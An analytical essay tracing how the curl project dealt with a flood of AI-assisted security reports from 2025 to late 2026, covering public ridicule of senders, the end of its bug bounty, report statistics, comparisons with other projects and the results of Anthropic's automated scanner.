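Stenberg defended ridicule as one of the better ways to teach people never to report a flaw unless they understand it and can reproduce it. He believed he was right to mock people who broke this rule and to be angry with them. But the conversation had also reminded him that the senders are often ordinary, misled people who might learn and change. He accepted that he needed to show restraint, because a sender might be a teenager who had made one mistake and would go on to do excellent work. He still wanted to find a way to keep "showing off the worst offenders" after curl left HackerOne.

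Stenberg could not reveal a name he didn't know, but the point about the alias is weaker than it seems because other people may know who is behind it. Security researchers build up a record on HackerOne under their usernames, and some show it to clients and employers. Ridicule could harm someone in that position, although nothing in Stenberg's account confirms that it harmed this person.

The alias does protect someone with a new account, because they can abandon it and open another. Ridicule, like bans and lost reputation points, hurts people who have built a reputation under one name more than those who send slop from throwaway accounts.

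### Whether ridicule worked

According to Brockmeier, Stenberg told the audience at FOSDEM two weeks later that public shaming had worked to some degree, but not enough to end the reports. He gave no figures. There is no sign of a strong effect in the list, which grew by one entry every twelve days in the ten weeks after evilginx's report, and then by one every nine days in the 19 weeks to 23 November. But Stenberg chose the entries, and curl was receiving more reports of every kind, so the list might have grown even faster without the ridicule.

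Ridicule probably has only a small effect. Stenberg writes in his 2026 guide that most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never sent it one before. Mocking one sender may teach that person something, but the next may never have heard of the list. In July 2025 Stenberg complained that if one of them went away, there were "a thousand more". The slop had practically gone by October 2026, but by then curl had stopped paying for reports and the AI tools had improved, so ridicule can't explain much of the decline.

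Publicity has two other benefits, neither of which depends on making fun of the senders. Stenberg told the FOSDEM audience that once he started talking loudly about slop, he heard from many other projects with the same problem. Maintainers who read the list can also learn what such reports look like.

Many outsiders sympathised with him. When Hackaday, a technology site, described the list in January 2026, one reader was in awe of the developers' tolerance after reading just two entries. Another found the reports extremely funny but would have hated to deal with them. Sympathy can also turn into abuse, as in October 2025, when a commenter under the list itself called the people who send such reports motherless idiots. Even if Stenberg moderates his own language, he has little control over how others treat the people he names.

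The risk of deterring honest reporters is harder to measure, because nobody can count the reports people decided not to send. Even Joshua Rogers, an experienced professional, hesitated at first for fear of the "hall of shame". He went ahead after checking carefully, as Stenberg wanted, but a student with a real finding might have kept quiet.

Careful people also file mistaken reports. Demi Marie Obenour told curl's mailing list in July 2025 that a few times she had reported a security issue that turned out not to be one, usually because of a legitimate disagreement about what counted as a security issue. If the team mistakes such a report for slop, it can later lift the reporter's ban, but it can't undo the public ridicule.

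An older convention ruled out ridiculing people who report security flaws. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, taught new members that researchers do a project a favour when they report a flaw in confidence, and that maintainers owe them a prompt reply, an investigation and credit in return. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that this convention no longer holds, because anyone can now get similar findings from an AI and the scarce skill is working out which of them are real. That weakens the case for giving every report special attention, but it doesn't follow that maintainers should mock the people who send bad ones. Valsorda says maintainers are free to ignore ordinary feedback.

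Stenberg's guide makes the same point as the ridicule, but in a friendlier way. In it, he asks reporters to begin with a few sentences of their own about the problem, and tells those who can't write them that they have "homework to do". In January, however, the project's official position was still harsh. Stenberg announced that curl would continue to ridicule "everyone who submits AI slop", ten days after he had acknowledged the need for restraint and spoken of exposing the worst offenders.

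## The last weeks of the bounty and the decision to end it

By late November 2025 Stenberg had tried asking reporters about their use of AI, instant bans and public ridicule, but false reports were still arriving. In July he had promised to spend the rest of the year evaluating the bounty. In his weekly email of 28 November, he introduced a new graph of the number of reports received through HackerOne each year. The graph was on the project's dashboard, a web page of statistics about curl.

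The team had received 140 reports so far in 2025, compared with 86 in all of 2024. It had labelled 28 of them as AI slop, up from six, and Stenberg considered that a conservative count. The share of reports it confirmed had fallen from almost 13% to below 6%. He suspected that AI had also misled many of the people whose reports weren't labelled as slop, because he could find no other explanation for why security researchers had "become so stupid this year".

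### The December rise

Only two reports arrived in the last week of November, and four came the week after. According to Stenberg's email of 6 December, none of the four described even an ordinary bug. Six more followed, and then twelve in the week before Christmas. The team confirmed none of the twelve, and several were slop. In his email of 20 December, Stenberg complained that he seemed to have done nothing all week but handle security reports.

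Around 19 December, Stenberg (2025) posted the graph on Mastodon with the comment "This is not working." He wrote that the number of reports was soaring while their quality was plummeting. Other maintainers replied with similar stories. Lars Marowsky-Brée had just received several pages, with screenshots, from someone who wanted a bounty for reporting that a public dashboard was "exposed" and leaking confidential data.

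Another reader, Clemens, pointed out that the trend stayed the same after subtracting the 35 reports the team had by then labelled as slop. He asked whether the team was undercounting slop or whether the rise had other causes. Stenberg answered that slop was very hard to assess. He repeated his suspicion about hidden AI use but called it "just one theory". The final figures for the year support Clemens's observation. The team received 95 more reports in 2025 than in 2024 but labelled only 31 more as slop, so about two thirds of the increase came from reports without that label.

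Nine reports arrived in Christmas week, one of them real. Stenberg gave a total of 181 reports for 2025 in an email on 2 January 2026, so about ten more must have arrived in the last few days of December. He thought it was possibly the most intense period of the year. The team received almost nine reports a week in the five weeks or so after 28 November, up from about three a week before that.

Many of the recent reports were about "CRLF injection", named after CR and LF, the characters that end a line of text. Protocols such as HTTP put each instruction on its own line, so an attacker who can insert these characters into someone else's data can add instructions. But in the reports to curl, the only person adding the characters was the user running curl or libcurl. The project added a note to its disclosure policy explaining that curl mostly doesn't try to stop this. Stenberg noted that he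 never heard from actual users who wanted curl to behave differently.

Good reports were arriving too, some by email instead of through HackerOne. By 2 January the project had six vulnerabilities ready to announce with its next release. The December figures are better than Stenberg's Mastodon post suggests. The team had confirmed at most eight of the first 140 reports (less than 6%) and ended the year with twelve out of 181, so it confirmed at least four in a period with 41 reports (about 10%). The numbers are small, and the team may have confirmed some older reports in December, but there is no sign that the share of real vulnerabilities was falling at that point. The team was struggling because the number of reports that weren't vulnerabilities had risen from fewer than three a week to almost eight.

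### A report of 736 lines

The reports were also getting longer. In an email of 27 December, Stenberg wrote that AI was by then "almost always used" and made nearly every report much longer than necessary. The longest report that week had 736 lines, and he thought 20 would have been enough.

A few days earlier, he had added a plea to curl's submission page for people to present their case "briefly and to the point" and not to let an AI help them "blab hundreds of lines". He shared it on Mastodon as bagder. One reader wondered whether the long reports came from people who used AI to translate. Stenberg thought most reporters were not native English speakers, but replied that translation doesn't turn a short report into a word salad of several hundred lines.

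This complaint differs from the one about slop. If nearly everyone used AI, that included people making honest attempts, and perhaps the person who reported the real vulnerability that week. A 736-line report takes a long time to read even if it is correct, because the maintainer has to find the claim in it.

By the time of his FOSDEM talk on 1 February, Stenberg had stopped reading such reports in full. He asked the sender to explain the problem in ten lines or less, because an ordinary question usually got another 200 lines in reply. This moves some of the work back to the reporter, who may still not understand the problem, since a chatbot can also write the short version.

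### Seven reports in sixteen hours

Stenberg wrote in an email on 9 January 2026 that the team had already received and closed ten reports that year, none of them "real". The following week began with seven reports in sixteen hours. At FOSDEM, Stenberg recalled spending an entire Monday reading them and arguing with the people who had sent them. He guessed that people had more time over the holidays.

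In an email of 16 January 2026, written that same week, Stenberg described some of these seven reports as "true and proper bugs", though the team eventually concluded that none was a vulnerability. According to the project's statistics, the team labelled only four reports as AI slop from 1 to 25 January, so at least three of the seven didn't get that label. The seven are easy to mistake for a burst of slop, partly because Stenberg told the story at FOSDEM in the middle of a list of foolish reports.

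The episode illustrates the problem of volume more than the problem of slop. Even a report of a real bug takes time, because the team first has to check whether an attacker could exploit it. Seven reports in one day leave little time for other work, even if every reporter is honest.

The team had received 20 reports by 16 January and 25 by 25 January, and had confirmed none of them as vulnerabilities. This could be chance rather than a further collapse in quality. At the 2025 confirmation rate, a run of 25 reports without a vulnerability would happen almost one time in five.

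Reports also slowed, from ten in the week to 16 January to five in the next nine days. Meanwhile, news had spread that the bounty would end, and Stenberg told the FOSDEM audience that the announcement alone had slowed the reports. This is a little odd if the reporters wanted money, because curl was still paying until the end of the month, which gave them a reason to hurry. Some may have thought the bounty had already closed, and the holiday rush may also have ended.

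### News before the announcement

The seven reports did not cause the decision. On 2 January, ten days before that Monday, Stenberg had told his subscribers to expect an announcement later in the month about how the project would handle the flood of reports. On 14 January he opened a pull request that removed the bounty from curl's documentation and mentioned it publicly. Two days later he told his subscribers that the main goal was to remove the incentive to send poorly researched reports, "AI generated or not".

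Reporters covered Stenberg's public pull request on GitHub before he merged it. heise's *curl*, one of the early articles, relied on his Mastodon post and the proposed change. The Register published its story on 21 January. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the new documentation, where the project said it had "concluded the hard way" that a bounty gives people too strong an incentive to make up problems in bad faith. The project would also no longer help researchers get rewards for curl flaws from anyone else.

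In an email of 23 January 2026, Stenberg described a "whirlwind" of articles and a stream of people asking questions he had planned to answer in a blog post. He published *The end of the curl bug-bounty* on the morning of Monday 26 January. Three minutes later he sent curl's mailing list a short notice, *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), with a link to the post. The bounty stayed open for the rest of that week. When he told the FOSDEM audience on 1 February that it had closed, they applauded.

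Most of the articles appeared before Stenberg's own, so some wrong details have persisted. AMR's *How lazy hacking killed cURL's bug bounty* dates the announcement to 21 January and credits the bounty with 78 confirmed vulnerabilities and 86,000 dollars in rewards. Those totals were correct in spring 2025. The 78 appears in statistics that Stenberg posted under the username bagder in April 2025, when the bounty turned six.

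In total, the bounty rewarded 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid 101,020 dollars by the project's own records, or about 1,160 dollars per vulnerability. The six flaws announced in January accounted for 7,100 dollars of the total. The Stack found a much lower total, 16,300 dollars, on curl's HackerOne profile. That is close to what curl had paid from its own donations before the Internet Bug Bounty took over in 2021, so the profile probably leaves out everything the Internet Bug Bounty paid afterwards.

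Ending the bounty also cost the project a little income. Stenberg had said in October 2024 that curl received 20% of the money the fund paid for each bounty.

### Three reasons and four changes

Stenberg blamed three trends for the decision. One was AI slop, which took a long time to debunk and was "hampering our will to live". Another was that people were sending worse reports than ever, even when there was no obvious sign of AI. At FOSDEM he gave the example of people who reported, as a critical flaw, that they could see curl's source code repository through its website, although the source code of an open-source project is supposed to be visible.

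These two trends may have the same cause, since Stenberg suspected AI was behind many of the human reports too. He also considered a more innocent explanation for the low confirmed rate, that researchers had found most of the easy flaws in the bounty's first five years. The figures offer little support for this explanation, since the team confirmed about as many vulnerabilities in 2025 as in 2024, but it is still possible because new AI tools helped people find several of the later ones.

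His third reason, which had less to do with AI, was that he had started to feel many reporters acted in bad faith. In his view, they twisted whatever they found into a critical vulnerability and argued for it at great length, but rarely wrote a fix or helped to improve curl in the long run. The bounty gave them a reason to act this way, because it paid for flaws but not fixes, and far more for critical flaws than minor ones.

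"Bad faith" is harder to reconcile with what he said at FOSDEM six days later. He said that reporters often got very upset when he banned them, because they thought they had been helping. He acknowledged that some might be lying, but he thought that many had believed in their reports, and this made him sad.

The project made four changes:

- It stopped paying for security reports, whatever the severity.
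- It stopped recommending HackerOne as the place to send them.
- It asked people to use GitHub's private reporting function instead, or to send an email.
- It would go on banning and ridiculing people who submitted AI slop.

In August, Stenberg had planned to leave HackerOne first and to end the payments only if that didn't help enough. Instead, he did both at once. He wanted a clean break that everyone would notice, and without a bounty he saw no need for HackerOne. Because both changes came on the same day, it is harder to tell which had an effect. The project returned to HackerOne within weeks, still without rewards, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again*.

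Stenberg admitted that the team's guesses might be wrong and that the reports might keep coming despite the plan, in which case the team would take further steps. He had decided against charging reporters a fee for now, and he didn't rule out bringing the bounty back.

Some users objected that curl was treating the symptoms and giving up an important way of finding flaws. According to Ars Technica's *Overrun with AI slop, cURL scraps bug bounties*, Stenberg largely agreed, but said that a small project could not change how "all these people and their slop machines work" and had to ensure its survival and the maintainers' "intact mental health". He believed that the best reporters would still report flaws without pay, though he had been less confident in his email of 16 January, where he wrote "We believe, hope really".

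### Was the confirmed rate below 5%?

In the announcement, Stenberg wrote that the confirmed rate had been somewhere above 15% in earlier years and had "plummeted to below 5%" from the start of 2025. "Not even one in twenty was *real*", he added. Many people have repeated this figure, but the project's own data don't support it. curl's *Project status dashboard* had these numbers on 25 January 2026, the day before the announcement (the percentages follow from the counts):

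| Year | Reports | Confirmed | Confirmed rate | Labelled AI slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97 | 5 | 5.2% | – |
| 2020 | 60 | 6 | 10.0% | – |
| 2021 | 74 | 13 | 17.6% | – |
| 2022 | 81 | 23 | 28.4% | – |
| 2023 | 102 | 18 | 17.6% | 2 |
| 2024 | 86 | 11 | 12.8% | 6 |
| 2025 | 181 | 12 | 6.6% | 37 |
| 2026, to 25 January | 25 | 0 | 0% | 4 |

The rate for 2025 was 6.6%, or about one report in fifteen. Including the reports from January 2026 lowers it to 5.8%, still above one in twenty. At FOSDEM, Stenberg gave an estimate lower than both rates, "one in 20, or one in 30".

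The lower figure may date from July 2025, when Stenberg counted about 5% for the year so far. The rate was 7% by 1 August and just under 6% in late November. The figure may instead be based on the number of CVEs that curl published that year. *A curl 2025 review* (Stenberg, 2025) puts this number at nine, and nine out of 181 is just under 5%, but this leaves out the six vulnerabilities that the project had ready at the end of the year and published in January.

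The correct figure doesn't weaken his argument much. The team read about eight reports for every vulnerability in 2024 and about fifteen in 2025. In May, the fall in the share of reports that identified vulnerabilities could still have been bad luck, but by August that was unlikely. Chance doesn't plausibly explain the full-year figure, because at the average rate of the previous six years, 181 reports would yield twelve or fewer vulnerabilities less than one time in a thousand.

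His figure for the earlier years is correct, since the team confirmed 76 of the 500 reports from 2019 to 2024, or 15.2%. But the rate varied widely over those years. In 2019, the bounty's first year, it was only 5.2%, lower than in 2025, even though chatbots that could write vulnerability reports were still years away. Stenberg has said that the bounty "stumbled a bit at first", and the new offer of money may well have attracted many speculative reports. So a low confirmed rate doesn't by itself prove that AI was involved.

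The table also shows that the number of confirmed vulnerabilities barely changed, from eleven in 2024 to twelve in 2025. The confirmation rate halved because the number of other reports more than doubled, from 75 to 169. Those 169 include an unknown number of useful reports about ordinary bugs.

The team labelled 20% of reports in 2025 as slop, the same share Stenberg had estimated in July. At FOSDEM he estimated that slop had reached 30 to 70% of submissions in late 2025 and early 2026, but between 28 November and 25 January the team labelled 13 of 66 reports as slop, which is still 20%. His estimate must include many reports that he suspected were slop but could not prove.

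### Other projects that paid

In the four quarters that HackerOne compared for Stenberg, reports rose sharply at curl but not at Ruby, Node or Rails. Curl also had more "noise" than the others. If money attracted the false reports, other projects that paid bounties should have had the same problem.

Stenberg suspected that the hope of money explained much of curl's trouble, but it can't explain why curl had so much more trouble than other projects that paid bounties. He acknowledged this and left the reason open for "further speculation and research".

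Money may still have been necessary to attract these reports without being enough. People trying to earn a bounty with a chatbot may have chosen curl because it is famous, or because it is written in C, which makes it easy to allege a memory error, although the main version of Ruby is also written largely in C. At FOSDEM, Stenberg wondered whether chatbots produce more claims about code that appears often in their training data, but he had not tested this. His own complaints may also have attracted reports by repeatedly putting curl's bounty in the news. There is little evidence for any of these explanations.

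The comparison is limited because HackerOne had an interest in showing that curl's experience was unusual on its platform. The figures also cover whole quarters, which can hide a sudden change at the end. Node.js had such a change. *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (Node.js, 2026) describes a significant increase in low-quality reports that had been building for years. Over the holidays it became more than the team could handle, with over 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January.

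The size of this increase depends on the baseline. NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js’ New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* puts the usual number at six or seven reports a month, which would make the increase more than fourfold. But OpenJS Foundation's *OpenJS Security Update Q2 2026* (2026) gives 352 reports over two years, or about fifteen a month, which would mean the number only doubled. The two years probably include part of the surge, so the true baseline may lie in between. The foundation, which hosts the Node project, had earlier described all of the 30 or so holiday reports as invalid in *OpenJS Security Update Q1 26* (2026), but Node's own announcement doesn't claim that all of them were.

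Node.js kept its HackerOne page open but restricted who could use it. On 21 January, five days before Stenberg's post, it announced that reporters would need a score of at least 1.0 on Signal, HackerOne's measure of how good a person's past reports have been. Newcomers could still send a limited number of reports at first, but from 19 February they had to contact the team on Slack instead.

The curl team had discussed nearly the same idea in August 2025, when Stenberg believed HackerOne had no such setting. Either HackerOne had added one since or he had missed it. In his January post he wrote only that the available settings had not been enough for curl.

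Apache Log4j, a widely used logging library for Java, had a similar problem that winter. Its bounty on YesWeHack, a European competitor of HackerOne, offered up to 10,000 euros for a critical flaw, according to YesWeHack's *Apache Log4j*. In *Addressing AI-slop in security*, a proposal on the project's mailing list that cites the end of curl's bounty, ppkarwasz wrote that the project had received 67 submissions since July 2024, half of them in the last two months. The rate had risen from about two a month to about seventeen. Perhaps one report in twenty described even a minor real issue, and the recent ones were overwhelmingly AI-generated. The volunteers were still answering all of them carefully, and ppkarwasz thought it was "time to draw a line".

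The rise in reports to curl probably had two parts. Curl's reports increased through most of 2025 while those of comparable programmes did not. Then, in December and January, reports jumped at curl, Node and Log4j at about the same time. This jump looks like the result of a change in how people everywhere were using AI, and nothing Stenberg did to curl's bounty could have caused it.

### Hackers, platforms or money

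AMR, who wrote about the decision for the bounty company Bugcrowd, uses AI tools for hacking and blames hackers who got lazy. Stenberg also blamed people, telling the FOSDEM audience that the problem was the human who passes on the AI's answer, not the AI itself, and that he couldn't fix the humans, "not even with AI". But AMR regards the end of the bounty as the loss of one of curl's best defences, while Stenberg hoped that curl's security might even improve if the team wasted less time. Bugcrowd sells bounty programmes, so it suits the company if the fault lies with individual hackers and not with the bounties.

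Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounties and later worked at HackerOne, discussed bug bounties more broadly at a security conference in San Francisco. Notes on her talk in *The Tyranny of Optimization and the Stability of Automated Governments* (Moussouris, 2026) include a section on the "enshittification" of bug bounties, a word the writer Cory Doctorow coined for how online platforms get worse as their owners put profit ahead of users. According to the notes, bounties were supposed to open security work to everyone, but inexperienced people now submit so many hallucinated flaws, believing them to be real, that maintainers are overwhelmed. The curl bounty is one of her examples.

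A platform can profit from having many reporters and many reports, while the customer has to spend time reading them. This fits Stenberg's complaints that HackerOne gave him too few controls. It fits less well with HackerOne hosting curl free of charge, since it earned nothing from curl directly. Luca, another maintainer who replied to Stenberg's December post, thought the owners of YesWeHack were trying really hard to stop the false reports, but compared this to facing a tsunami with "a portable umbrella".

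Stenberg suspected that reporters called everything critical because they wanted the top reward, and some evidence supported this. But reporters may also exaggerate to get attention, and a chatbot will exaggerate without any motive if someone asks it for a report that sounds alarming.

The case hardest to reconcile with the theory came from an audience member at FOSDEM. According to Brockmeier, the attendee's project had never offered a bounty, yet its security reports had increased by 600%. The attendee asked what a project could do without a bounty to turn off. Stenberg replied that there were many ways to limit reports, but all of them made it harder for people to report anything.

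## Whether ending the payments stopped the false reports

By spring 2026, a few weeks after curl stopped paying for reports, AI slop had almost vanished. Stenberg's explanation predicted this drop, but the drop doesn't prove him right, because the project also changed reporting platforms twice in those weeks and AI tools were getting better at finding real flaws. The team's workload still grew, because people sent more reports than they ever had while curl was paying for them.

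### February on GitHub

In his weekly email of 12 February 2026, Stenberg wrote that reports had become less frequent, though he thought this might be a temporary effect of leaving HackerOne. The new GitHub inbox had already received some slop. It had also received an unpaid report of a real vulnerability, caused by a mistake more than two decades old.

GitHub's private reporting function disappointed the team. It had no way to publish or label rejected reports, and it emailed out the full text of every report, which could leak secrets. The team also couldn't discuss a report there without the reporter seeing the discussion. Stenberg called the move to GitHub a mistake, and on 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

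In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg wrote that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially" since the bounty ended, but he wasn't sure that the lack of money was the reason. He thought the senders, whom he called "sloptimists", might not have found the new address yet and might return once curl accepted reports through HackerOne again. March was a useful test because the old address worked again but there was still no bounty.

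### More reports, and better ones

Reports picked up again in March 2026, but without most of the slop. In his weekly email of 13 March, Stenberg wrote that plenty of reports were arriving and that slop "may" have dropped. No reporter had asked about the missing reward. Six reports arrived the following week, and Stenberg wrote that obvious slop was still less frequent than before the bounty ended. By early April he was spending hours a day on reports. He said the AI slop tsunami had become a "plain security report tsunami" (quoted in Willison 2026).

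Figures Stenberg published on 22 April showed that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. The team was confirming 15 to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, up from 6.6% in 2025 and about the same as the average for 2019 to 2024. Almost every report now involved AI, which he could tell from the wording and from duplicates that matched in more detail than two people writing independently would produce.

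In October Stenberg wrote that slop had been practically gone since the spring. The project had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, and every one had involved AI to some extent.

Many of the reports were still wrong, though. In November Stenberg put the share that described an ordinary bug at about 43% for earlier in 2026. Together with the April figures, this allows a rough comparison with the first seven months of 2025:

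| | January to July 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 2.3 | about 7 |
| Confirmed vulnerability | 7% | 15–16% |
| Ordinary bug | 26% | about 43% |
| Neither | 67% | about 41% |
| Reports per week that were neither | 1.5 | about 3 |

The share of reports that found nothing wrong in the code fell a lot, but the number of such reports probably rose. Some must have been duplicates of correct reports, and according to Stenberg's weekly email of 11 April 2026, the problem in several recent ones was unclear documentation. So the invented functions and faked crashes had largely disappeared, but the team still had to reject several reports a week.

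### Separating the possible causes

The change of platform can't by itself explain the drop in slop, which was common on HackerOne in January and rare there in March. The move to GitHub may well explain why February was quiet, since the volume of reports rose again after curl moved back. HackerOne also revised its code of conduct after the surge in reports that began in February. Lee says that many researchers adjusted once they understood how their reports affected the people receiving them, but gives no figures.

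The remaining explanations are the end of the payments and better tools. When a Mastodon user asked what curl had changed to get better reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". He didn't mention the end of the payments, which he had emphasized in January. But he was probably right that the tools explain the good reports, because removing a reward may drive away people who make things up but doesn't help anyone find a real flaw.

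The 2025 figures support him. Without the 37 reports labelled as slop, the team would have confirmed 12 of the remaining 144, or about 8%. For the confirmation rate to reach 15 or 16%, the other reports must also have improved.

Reports also improved at other projects. In April Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other open-source projects were seeing the same trend, and people from 27 of them said yes, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and Wireshark. curl's decision about its bounty can't have caused the improvement at those projects. Ruby was also on the list, even though it had been one of the paying projects in HackerOne's comparison. Stenberg called the poll unscientific, and projects with a different experience had less reason to answer.

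It is harder to say why the bad reports stopped. Better tools could also explain this, if people who used to paste in bugs a chatbot had invented were now pasting in real ones, without being any more careful. If that were the whole explanation, bad reports should have declined even at organisations that still paid for reports.

### What happened where the money remained

HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, a record for the platform and 76% more than a year earlier, according to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026). The share of valid reports held steady at roughly 25%. Rice reasonably takes this as evidence that the extra reports were as good as the old ones, but the number of invalid reports still rose from about 20,000 in March 2025 to about 35,000 in March 2026.

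Rice uses curl as an example of reports improving when skilled researchers adopt better tools, but doesn't mention that curl had stopped paying for reports. If better tools had been enough, the share of valid reports should have risen across the platform, as it did at curl.

Bugcrowd fared worse. Its submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Nextcloud, which makes open-source file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports". Elastic, a software company that had usually received 600 to 850 bounty reports a year, saw a huge increase in AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026. Sophos, a security company that pays up to $80,000 for a report, writes that its ratio of valid to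 invalid reports had always been low and that AI made the problem much worse.

So bad reports were increasing at several paying programmes in the same months that slop was disappearing from curl, even though people everywhere could use the same AI models. This is the best evidence that money mattered. It isn't conclusive, because many bounties cover websites and products whose source code outsiders can't read, while an AI tool that can read all of curl's code has a much better chance of checking its own claims. Nextcloud, an open-source project that was still paying, is the closest comparison, and its experience supports Stenberg's theory.

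GitHub and Google kept paying for reports but changed what they paid for. IT Brew reports that GitHub decided in May to reward low-risk findings with branded merchandise instead of money. In April, Google had shifted some of its programmes towards flaws that are harder for automated AI tools to find. Both changes reduce the income from reports that are easy to produce with AI.

There is also some evidence against the theory from curl itself, where people evidently submit AI output they haven't understood even when there is no reward. In January Stenberg wrote that curl had not yet seen low-quality AI submissions among its proposed code changes, for which it pays nothing. In his weekly email of 24 October 2026, he reported a steep rise in changes made with AI. Some were good, but many came with a long, generated "word salad", and he suspected that some contributors didn't understand what they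 were submitting. The project limited everyone to two open proposals at a time.

Better tools most likely brought the good reports, and the tools and the end of the payments most likely combined to get rid of most of the slop. The evidence doesn't show how much each contributed, because curl stopped paying within weeks of the release of the new models that Lee says caused the February surge.

People kept reporting real flaws after the payments ended. curl had published 45 CVEs in 2026 by mid-September, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 September, and it published another 24 in October. The 19 planned for 9 December would bring the year's total to 88. Six of those date from January, when the bounty was still open. The other 82 would nearly match the 87 that the bounty rewarded in almost seven years, and at its average payment they would have cost about 95,000 dollars.

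### More work with less slop

A false report takes the team's time, but a confirmed vulnerability usually takes more, because it also needs a patch and an advisory. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* on 26 May that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. He was spending almost all his working time on them.

Stenberg's wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time, and he was worried about his teammates. He wrote that the pressure was mainly mental, because the team could have ignored the reports but felt responsible for software that runs on so many devices.

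AI had made it cheaper to find flaws, but not to assess them. In his October slides, Stenberg quoted an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000. Stenberg had complained in January 2024 that false reports were easy to produce and slow to reject, and accurate reports were now similarly easy to produce and slow to assess.

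In June the project released fixes for 18 vulnerabilities at once, a record at the time. Stenberg (2026) had already announced on 15 June, in *curl summer of bliss*, that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. During that break, the team closed the HackerOne form and ignored security reports sent by email. Only customers with paid support contracts could still get help. Stenberg told anyone who asked about emergencies that the team would read about them in August.

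The rules for organisations that assign CVEs require a response within 72 hours for some critical vulnerabilities. When somebody pointed this out before the break, Stenberg replied that the team could ignore reports anyway, and that the body above curl in the CVE system could step in if necessary, which it never had to do. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) recalls only one report that month, which was sent to his private address and which he ignored. The maintainers travelled, reviewed neglected code changes and remembered why they enjoyed the work. He called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

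Stenberg also noted that no company had bought a support contract to cover the July break, and concluded that commercial users weren't worried. But some may not have heard about the break, and others may have been worried but unwilling to pay. He couldn't yet say whether attackers had benefited, though he would have been surprised if they had.

At the spring rate, the team would have received more than thirty reports in July, and it expected many of them to arrive when the form reopened. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 8 August 2026 that the first came after 30 minutes, but that only seven arrived that week, one of them a real vulnerability. But by mid-September, twenty vulnerabilities were waiting for publication, and the project brought its next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg was also on the security teams of a few other projects, where reports had kept arriving in July at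 nearly the same high rate.

### Smaller flaws in public

curl published 24 vulnerabilities on 14 October, another record. Within days about ten new reports a day were coming in, and the team decided that it had to change its procedure again. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that from 26 October people should report flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub. Only high and critical ones would stay private on HackerOne. Over the last few years the team had quickly judged more than 90% of submissions to be less than high.

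Stenberg didn't expect handling reports in public to reduce the work per report, but more people could share it. After each release, researchers had been running AI tools on the published fixes to look for omissions and similar mistakes. If they could see the fixes earlier, they might find these problems before the release.

Attackers can read the issues too, which gives them slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Stenberg saw no way to avoid that, so the rule excludes serious flaws. Some people worried that a reporter might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it. Stenberg considered this unlikely, because reporters almost never understate what they have found.

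The team had also discussed dismissing all low-severity reports, but a reporter can appeal, and someone else would then issue the CVE. Stenberg instead wanted to reject more reports of bugs that couldn't harm any real user. AI tools were combining curl's hundreds of options in sequences that no sensible program would use and reporting whatever went wrong.

### "Ignore the slop"

People who object to AI on ethical grounds often tell Stenberg to ignore AI-generated reports. On 22 October he answered that this "cannot be done". Many of the reports describe real problems, and a vulnerability is just as dangerous to users if an AI found it. He argued that people can dislike the technology, but that pretending a proven flaw doesn't exist would be a disservice to curl's users, or even a betrayal. No law requires the project to fix flaws, but its reputation depends on doing so.

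Stenberg had ignored every report for a month that summer, whatever tool had produced it, but this was only a postponement, and anyone with a real finding could send it in August. His critics, however, wanted him to reject accurate reports permanently because of how people had found the bugs.

His argument wouldn't have worked as well in 2025, when the reports that were obviously AI-generated were mostly false.

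### Anthropic's 45 findings

In late October the curl maintainer Max Dymond signed the project up for OSS Scanner, a free service that scans important open-source software for vulnerabilities. It is run by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 14 November 2026, Anthropic had recently reported a high-severity flaw in curl, so he thought joining could be useful. A scan in the spring with Anthropic's Mythos model had found only one low-severity problem.

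On 5 November the team received an automated email that announced 45 security vulnerabilities in curl. Anthropic's system rated one as medium and the rest as low. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team set aside. Each finding came with its own report and a script to trigger the fault, and many with a suggested patch. Stenberg posted the 45 on GitHub over several days to spare his colleagues, and on 18 November he published their verdicts:

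| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The patch for the completely wrong finding would have replaced correct code with code that contained the vulnerability it was meant to fix. The team also lowered the medium rating to low, so none of the five confirmed flaws was serious.

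Only 11% of the claims turned out to be vulnerabilities, which is below the average for 2026 and a poor result by the measure Stenberg used to show the bounty's decline. The two figures are hard to compare because the team had recently raised its standard for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. But 41 of the 45 findings (91%) pointed to something that needed fixing, and the team had dealt with 30 of them by 18 November. A year earlier, only about 15% of the 809 issues from ZeroPath and Aisle had led to fixes.

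The scanner typically erred by calling a real bug a vulnerability, so the team usually improved the code after checking its findings, whereas evilginx's invented HTTP/3 crash had left nothing to fix. The team had also asked for the scanner's findings, as it had for Rogers's list.

Stenberg still complained that the reports were far too long, that most of the patches needed human work, and that the bugs were largely theoretical ones no user had ever run into. He wrote that it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings continued to be so trivial.

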